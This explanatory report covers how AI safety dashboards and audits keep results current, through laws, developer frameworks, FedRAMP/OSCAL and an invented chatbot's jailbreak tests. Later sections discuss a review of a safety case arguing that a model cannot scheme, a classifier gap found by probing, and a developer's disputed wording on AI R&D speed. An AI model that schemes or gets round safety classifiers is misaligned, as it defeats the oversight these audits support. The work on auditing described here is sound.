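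The law leaves each large developer to define "substantially modified" in its published safety framework. This gives developers some freedom to decide which updates count, but dashboard owners can look up the definition to see which updates will come with new safety information and which ones they need to test themselves.

Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to the office. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so a public dashboard can't show even recent ones.

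New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A few differences matter here:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Different schedule for internal-use summaries | The developer sets it | The state office must agree |
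| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York also requires large developers to keep a current disclosure statement on file. They must renew it every two years, when ownership of the model changes or when the information materially changes, whichever comes first. But the law lists the statement's contents as the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the renewal rule doesn't set an expiry date for safety results.

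Other laws could change which reporting rules apply. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that a draft U.S. Senate bill would override state AI laws. A dashboard that says it follows SB 53 should give the date of the text it used.

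### What developers promise

Developers' own policies can go further than the law, but they can also change faster. Each of the twelve policies in METR's comparison described how the company might update it. California now requires large developers to review their policies at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Anthropic has the clearest reporting interval. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have relied more on events to trigger new reports or assessments. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, applies to new frontier models, and to significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model if the earlier report no longer reasonably fits. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework,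 from September 2025, also ties new assessments mainly to gains in capability. Developers revise these documents often, so a dashboard's owner should cite the version number and check for a newer version.

The two kinds of rule work best together, as in the invented company's expiry condition, because each can miss something on its own. Anthropic could publish on time and still leave a model unexamined for months after a change, while OpenAI could miss changes it doesn't consider significant.

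Vague wording is a bigger problem than the choice of reporting rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often made it impossible to tell whether a company had kept a commitment. Some commitments had also weakened over time, and without change logs outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

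The scores apply to 2025 documents and measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a company with a vague policy may still test carefully every week. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practice already in use on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so clearer promises seem possible. A dashboard can likewise promise to update "every Monday", which is easy to check, instead of "as appropriate", a promise nobody can show has been broken.

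A company could start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which combines the EU Code with parts of SB 53 and has a section on updating reports.

### Machine-readable evidence with an expiry date

Cloud security rules are a more useful model for a dashboard because they cover continuing checks as well as occasional reports. FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services for federal agencies, used to depend on long written documents and yearly assessments. Under its newer approach, FedRAMP 20x, which began in 2025, providers show that they meet a set of security goals, with automated checks where possible and results that other software can read.

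FedRAMP's pilot rules of late 2025 required providers to repeat checks on machines and software at least every seven days for low-impact services and every three days for moderate-impact ones. For things that are hard to check automatically, such as staff procedures, the limit was three months. FedRAMP has revised the program as it goes, so anyone copying the exact numbers should use the current rules.

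The invented company could divide its checks the same way, running its automated jailbreak test weekly and having specialists review the chatbot's behaviour every few months, with a separate date for each. Many cloud checks have a definite answer, such as whether a database is encrypted. But a jailbreak test uses a sample of attempts and a grader that makes mistakes, so even a recent result can be wrong.

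OSCAL, a format from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), can store this kind of evidence. Its model for assessment results has an entry called an observation, with a field for when someone collected the evidence and another for when it stops being valid. Here is a simplified observation for the invented test of 2 March:

```
observation
  description   970 refusals in 1,000 graded jailbreak attempts
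  method        TEST
  subject       example-co/support-bot-february
  evidence      link to the run log
  collected     2026-03-02T11:00:00Z
  expires       2026-04-01T11:00:00Z
```

OSCAL requires a collection date for each observation but not an expiry date, so a valid file can contain evidence that never expires. A dashboard should reject any observation without an expiry date. The expiry date also doesn't update automatically when the company replaces the model, as it did on 20 March, so a program has to detect the change and bring the date forward.

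OSCAL doesn't have the fields for AI tests that the researchers' formats have, such as the grader's version, but a company could link to a fuller record. For a company that already uses OSCAL for security audits, this is probably easier than adding a second system. Other companies would gain little from OSCAL and can add the two dates to their own records instead.

### When an old claim becomes deceptive

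A stale figure can be an honest mistake, but it can also break consumer protection law, as happened with a privacy seal in the United States.

The company TRUSTe checked websites' privacy practices and let those that passed display its seal. It told the public that it recertified each company every year. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), TRUSTe failed to do this in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013, while the seals stayed on the websites. The FTC also complained that TRUSTe let websites keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled in November 2014, agreeing to pay $200,000 and not to misrepresent its certification process.

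The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions, even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone. Under that test, the wording of the invented page matters as much as the age of the result.

| Statement on 6 April | What the company did | How similar to TRUSTe |
|---|---|---|
| "97%, tested 2 March" | Stopped testing after 2 March | Not very, because the statement is dated and still true |
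| "We test every week" | Stopped testing after 2 March | Very, because the company stated a schedule and didn't keep it |
| "We test every week. Latest result: 97%" | Tested weekly, but the export failed | Partly, because the schedule is true but "latest" is false |
| "Status: green. Updated today" | Stopped testing after 2 March | Partly, because readers may reasonably assume a recent test |

The second row applies almost directly. Customers can't see whether a company ran its tests, just as visitors to a website couldn't see whether TRUSTe had done its review. The length of the lapse would matter too. TRUSTe's failures went on for years, so one missed Monday that the company quickly disclosed would make a much weaker case.

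Other parts of the TRUSTe case apply less well to dashboards. Whether TRUSTe did an annual review is a yes-or-no question, while people can disagree about whether a result still applies after a small update. The case also ended in a settlement, so no court decided how far the principle extends. The FTC generally has no power over genuine nonprofits, which run several of the public dashboards.

California's and New York's laws on frontier models prohibit a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. A developer whose export failed overnight would probably be protected by this exception. If staff knew about the failure for a month and didn't correct the page, good faith would be hard to argue.

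Under these rules, a company that promises weekly tests takes on more legal risk than one that promises to update "periodically", even though the weekly promise is more useful to readers. Customers can correct for this by asking for a stated interval in the contract and treating a page with no stated interval as undated.

### What frequent reporting costs

Part of the cost of a report is fixed, so reporting takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a quarterly report took $20,000 of staff time, four reports a year would cost 8% of revenue for a company that earns $1 million a year and 0.016% for one that earns $500 million.

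The California legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A frontier developer below the $500 million threshold has to publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, but no safety results. The EU Code lets small and medium-sized companies ask the AI Office for help with monitoring and simplifies some of their management duties. But a small developer's model can be as risky as a large one's, and its users may get no results at all.

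Frequent deadlines can also change which tests a company runs. Suppose the invented company's automated jailbreak test costs $500 and a two-week review by five specialists costs $50,000.

| Schedule | Automated test, per year | Specialist review, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly test, review every six months | $26,000 | $100,000 | $126,000 |
| Both every month | $6,000 | $600,000 | $606,000 |
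| Automated test every three days, no review | $61,000 | None | $61,000 |

If a customer insisted that every result on the page be less than a month old, the company would probably choose the last row. The page would look more up to date, but it might miss a kind of attack that specialists would have found and the automated prompts didn't include. Some informative studies can't meet a monthly deadline, however much the company spends. For example, a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help, can take months.

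A dashboard should give each kind of test its own interval, as FedRAMP did, and let the less demanding test trigger the more demanding one, as the EU Code does. Calculating a retest interval can help set the number of days. The American Enterprise Institute argues that transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to fix the number of days in law, but a dashboard's owner knows the system and can choose a specific number.

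For the invented company, the public commitment could be this short:

> We run our automated test every Monday and before any change to the chatbot's model or safeguards goes live. Its results expire after 14 days, or at once if the chatbot changes. Specialists review the chatbot every six months. We show the date of every test and list the ones we missed. If we change these rules, we will explain why within 30 days.

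The rule to test before each change comes from the EU Code, and the 30-day period comes from SB 53. If weekly tests prove too expensive, the company should change "every Monday" to "every month" before it misses a test, and lengthen the 14-day limit to match.

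## Audit a claim of continuous assurance

An auditor could easily check the example company's promise to test its chatbot every Monday. Suppose the sales team shortens that promise on the public page to "continuously monitored". Customers will probably read this as a claim of continuous assurance, meaning that the green status is correct at any time. But the company could defend the phrase by pointing to almost anything, even a program that checks every minute whether the server is on. Before testing the claim, the auditor has to get the company to agree on a version that evidence could show to be false.

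### Where the idea comes from

Accountants worked on continuous checking long before AI developers did, because a yearly audit can miss an error for months. In the late 1980s, Miklos Vasarhelyi and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories built a system that compared billing data with expected values and alerted auditors to large differences. In 1999, a joint report by the Canadian and American accounting institutes defined continuous auditing as independent auditors giving written assurance on events as they happen or shortly afterwards. A company that monitors its own chatbot doesn't meet this definition, even if it reports quickly, because it isn't independent.

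No single measurement can establish whether a chatbot is safe. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power handle such questions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Traditional safety cases change little between redesigns, but engineers keep updating a dynamic safety case while the system is in use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) traces the idea of a dynamic safety case to a 2015 paper by Denney, Pai and Habli.

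UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, connects the argument to live data through safety performance indicators. Each indicator has a threshold and belongs to a specific claim, so breaching the threshold counts against that claim. For the invented chatbot, the claim could be that it resists jailbreaks, and the indicator could be its refusal rate, with a minimum of 95%. Server uptime would be a poor indicator, because the server can run perfectly while the chatbot gives harmful answers.

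In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) use "continuous assurance" for work that covers a system's design, operation and later changes. In their framework, a claim reopens if confidence in it drops below a set level, such as 0.95. After an update, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then use cost and importance to safety to decide which evidence to renew first. So far they have implemented only the design stage, for a hypothetical robot that inspects nuclear stores, so reopening claims during operation is still a proposal.

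### Keep a safety case valid after an update

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer a pattern for systems that keep changing. Its main claim is that "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U", and the developer supports it with four things:

- proof that it followed its procedure for changes
- tests in which the new version does not do significantly worse than the old one
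- indicators that stay within limits the developer declared in advance
- a log of who rechecked and approved the updated safety case

The evidence needs timestamps and automatic links to earlier versions, and the invented page's 97% has neither.

A developer can avoid finding a significant difference between versions by testing too little. If the old version refuses 97 of 100 attempts and the new one refuses 91 of 100, the fall isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Lee and colleagues use a stricter rule for systems with no agreed right answers, and it would help here too. The developer chooses the largest acceptable fall in advance and has to show that the real fall is smaller.

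Suppose the invented company sets two points as the largest acceptable fall. If both versions score 97% on 1,000 attempts each, the 95% interval for the fall reaches 1.5 points, so the new version passes. With only 100 attempts each, the interval reaches 4.7 points, so the small test counts against the company and it has to test more.

The case study in *A Structured Approach* applies a different pattern to a government system for scoring tenders, so the pattern for systems that change still lacks a worked trial.

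### Update confidence while the system runs

Herd and Heinemann describe a way to change the confidence in a claim as new evidence arrives. They divide an opinion about the claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it, the three parts are:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Their example is software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. These counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then added uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the test data.

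In a driving simulation, a monitor checked ten video frames at a time. It counted a frame as a violation if the software missed at least half of the nearby cones. One violation in ten frames gives a belief of 9/12, a disbelief of 1/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12.

Herd and Heinemann add a penalty that moves some belief straight to disbelief, in proportion to the violations. Without it, adding the ten frames to the test counts would barely change the belief of 0.956, because the test was so large. If the share moved equals the window's disbelief, one bad frame lowers the belief from 0.956 to about 0.88. In the simulation, belief fell at each violation and recovered slowly.

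The quick fall in belief suits safety work, where missing a real problem is usually worse than investigating a false alarm. But the penalty departs from ordinary probability by design, so a dashboard shouldn't present a belief of 0.88 as an 88% chance that the system is safe.

Two limits matter for a chatbot. The simulation had the true position of every cone, but nobody knows which of a live chatbot's answers are harmful until a person or a grader checks them. The update rule also changes the confidence level only when evidence arrives, so if the monitor stops, the last level stays in place, like the flat line from the Pushgateway. Herd and Heinemann suggest raising the uncertainty as evidence ages but leave the details for later work. An auditor can switch off the monitor on a test copy and check whether the confidence falls.

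### Turn "continuously monitored" into a claim that can fail

The auditor and the invented company could replace the phrase with these terms:

| Question | Answer in the new claim |
|---|---|
| Which property? | The chatbot refuses at least 95% of 1,000 prompts drawn at random from the company's jailbreak collection |
| Which versions? | The model, system prompt, filters and tools that customers are using at that moment |
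| What maximum age? | 14 days since the test |
| What share of the time? | The page shows a valid result at least 95% of the time from 1 June to 31 August |
| What happens on a breach? | The status stops being green within an hour, and the page lists the breach |

A page that always showed "No valid result" would never mislead anyone, but it wouldn't give any assurance either. The auditor should therefore count the time a page shows "No valid result" separately from the time it shows a stale result. Both reduce the share of time with a valid result, but only stale results mislead readers.

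A promise of 95% with a public list of breaches is easier to keep than a promise of 100% and gives customers more information, though the company may object that 95% sounds bad next to "continuously". A single late export would break a promise of 100%, and the company would have a strong reason to hide the breach.

### The audit in eight steps

The company and the findings in this table are invented. On 13 August, the company moved the chatbot to a new model, but nobody changed the weekly test, which kept running on the old model.

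| Step | What the auditor does | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim | Agrees the wording and period with the company before seeing any results | The company accepts the terms above |
| 2. Sample displayed figures | Saves the page at 59 random moments that only the auditor knows | The status is green every time |
| 3. Trace each figure to a run | Recomputes each score from the run's log | All 59 scores are correct |
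| 4. Compare versions and ages | Checks each run against the chatbot in use at that moment | All the results are under 14 days old, but 12 are for the old model |
| 5. Request undisplayed runs | Asks for every run, including trials and abandoned ones | A trial of the new model on 12 August never reached the page |
| 6. Test failure behaviour | Causes faults on a test copy of the dashboard | The status turns grey when results get too old, but stays green when the model changes |
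| 7. Rerun a sample | Tests the chatbot in use with 1,000 fresh prompts | It refuses 912 |
| 8. Report exceptions | Lists each failure with its cause and effect | The claim fails |

The order matters because if the auditor saw the results before settling the terms of the claim, the auditor and the company could choose terms that the company already met. If the company knew the sampling times, it could refresh the page just before each one. Past pages are harder to sample because the company may not have kept them and public web archives save pages at irregular times, so it's best to start saving pages at the beginning of the period.

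The third step would reveal any figure that did not come from a run, and the auditor would then use the tests for placeholder data on it. If the company had signed and timestamped its records, the auditor could be more confident that nobody had altered the logs before the audit.

An audit that checked only dates would have passed this company, because every result was recent.

In the trial that the dashboard didn't show, the new model refused 183 of 200 attempts, or 91.5%. The 95% interval runs from about 88% to 95%, so the company could fairly argue that the trial didn't prove a failure. But the company had promised to test before any change went live, and a poor score in a small trial was a good reason to run the full test.

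Step six explains the 12 exceptions. The dashboard's version check read the model's name from the test settings instead of from the live chatbot, so it compared the old model with itself. The company can fix this in an afternoon.

The rerun shows how much the mistake mattered. The displayed score was 97% from 1,000 prompts on the old version, and the new version scored 91.2% on 1,000 fresh ones. The standard error of the difference is:

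√(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000 + 0.912 × 0.088 / 1,000) = 0.0105, or 1.05 points

The fall is therefore 5.8 points (95% interval about 3.7 to 7.9), which is too large to be luck. Over twenty independent attempts, an attacker's chance of at least one success would rise from about 46% to 84%.

The auditor drew the fresh prompts from the same collection, so the interval already allows for chance differences between the two sets. If the auditor had written new attacks instead, they might have been harder, and the auditor would have had to test the old version on them too, to tell whether the model had got worse or the prompts had got harder. The status would be the same either way, because the interval for the new score is about 89% to 93%, which is below the 95% mark.

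The auditor's public report could be this short:

> We checked the page at 59 random moments from 1 June to 31 August. At 12 of them, the green status came from tests of a model that customers no longer used. The cause was a faulty version check. The current chatbot refused 91.2% of 1,000 jailbreak attempts, below the company's 95% mark. The company did not display a trial on 12 August that scored 91.5%. We did not check whether the jailbreak collection includes the newest attacks.

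### How many displayed figures to sample

If the page is stale for a share p of the time, the chance of finding it current at all n randomly chosen moments is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. An auditor who finds no exceptions in 59 moments can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the page was stale less than 5% of the time. With 58 moments the chance is 5.1%, slightly above the 5% limit for 95% confidence.

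An auditor can also allow a few exceptions by taking a larger sample.

| To support this claim at 95% confidence | No exceptions | At most 1 | At most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale less than 10% of the time | 29 moments | 46 | 61 |
| Stale less than 5% of the time | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Stale less than 1% of the time | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The smallest sample takes the least work, but it would often fail to support a true claim. A page that is stale only 1% of the time has a 45% chance of at least one exception in 59 moments. With 124 moments and up to two exceptions allowed, the same page would pass about 87% of the time. The auditor has to choose the plan in advance, because taking more samples after an exception until the page passes would make the stated confidence false.

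At the invented company, the auditor found 12 exceptions in 59 samples, a rate of 20% with a 95% interval of about 12% to 32%. The auditor can reject the claim without taking more samples.

The calculation is valid only if the auditor picks moments at random across the whole period. Fifty-nine screenshots from one afternoon would provide almost no evidence about the other 91 days. The result also applies only to the period audited, and a dashboard that is stale less than 5% of the time could still be stale for 18 days in a year.

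On a dashboard with many entries, the auditor samples random pairs of an entry and a moment, which can miss a serious fault in one entry. Suppose one entry out of 40 is always stale and the rest are always correct. Then 2.5% of all pairs are stale, and a random sample of 59 pairs has about a 22% chance of missing the bad entry. The auditor should therefore check the most important entries separately, such as the one used to decide whether the chatbot stays online.

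### What outside reviewers found

Published reviews of AI developers concern written safety arguments rather than dashboards, but the reviewers had similar trouble with versions and dates.

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing it, and reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that they couldn't tell exactly which system it covered. The "AI model" could be the language model alone, or also the tools, long-term memory and safeguards around it. The safety case applies to "internal deployment", but it doesn't specify whether that means a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

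The reviewers also found no adequate account of how long the argument would hold. The safety case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, but Google DeepMind was working to improve some of them, such as a model's awareness of its own situation. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state a period of validity and the events that require a new assessment, including model updates, jumps in capability and wider deployment. They add that evidence for one version does not guarantee anything about the next unless the developer controls changes and repeats its tests.

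These criticisms are fair if Google DeepMind used the safety case to approve a deployment. The reviewers weren't sure that it did, and they had little contact with the company. A research paper can reasonably leave out an expiry date, but its conclusion needs one when someone copies it to a dashboard.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states which models its conclusions cover. Like those of Anthropic's February report, they apply only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and so not to Claude Mythos Preview. A dashboard that labelled the finding only "Anthropic" would omit that limit.

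Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it covered February to July, and Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated AI research at "low" but was less confident in it because its best tests had saturated. A dashboard that copied only the rating would have shown no change. Anthropic also disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Checking a sample of displayed ratings would probably not catch such a gap, but deliberately sending the classifier content it should block might.

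METR disagreed with how the report described the speed of Anthropic's research. The disagreement concerned a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

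Anthropic's public report described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

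METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, so it thought the public wording understated the acceleration.

METR's estimate supports the criticism but doesn't settle whether Anthropic was above or below the cut-off of two. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With this much uncertainty, 1.97 and 2.03 are practically the same result, but the cut-off puts them in different categories. A dashboard should show the number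 and its interval whenever a status is this close to changing.

In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic didn't concede in doing so that the August wording was wrong, but anyone still showing "not yet by a factor of 2" after that date had a stale entry.

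METR published its review on 5 November, 83 days after the report and 113 days after the date of the models it discussed. An outside review can correct a developer's claim, but it also has an as-of date and needs an expiry condition.

### What evaluators can see and publish

Access and publication rights varied even among METR's projects at Anthropic in autumn 2026. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access, benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate project in October, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report.

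Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much deeper access for METR, similar to an employee's. Six METR staff got company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the evaluators publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

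| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | What the developer could do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: test of Claude Mythos 5.1 | The model for ten business days, and information from Anthropic | Review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final text |
| Anthropic: October review | The internal risk report | Veto or redact it, though Anthropic did neither |
| Anthropic: embedded METR staff | Internal tools, data and staff | Redact some information, but not veto the report |
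| OpenAI: embedded assessors | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

The embedded staff could audit far more than the earlier reviewers could. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's team worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks to assess its research speed, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. An evaluator with that kind of access can look for runs the dashboard doesn't show instead of relying on the developer's list.

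But readers saw only part of what the team saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe which important evidence was missing, so readers know where they have to trust METR's judgement.

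METR accepts no payment for this work, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Developers still decide which evaluators get access, so an evaluator who wants to return may have some reason to be lenient.

OpenAI's right to ask for delays matters most for stale results, because a delayed report can describe a model that users no longer have. Redactions can also stop outsiders from checking which model version was tested and when. A developer that needs to hide the details of a test can usually still let the evaluator publish the version and date.

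The invented company has fewer secrets and can offer its auditor better terms. The contract should let the auditor choose the sampling times, see every run and publish the exceptions within ten business days. The company could redact customers' data and the text of working jailbreaks, but not scores, dates, model versions or the number of exceptions.
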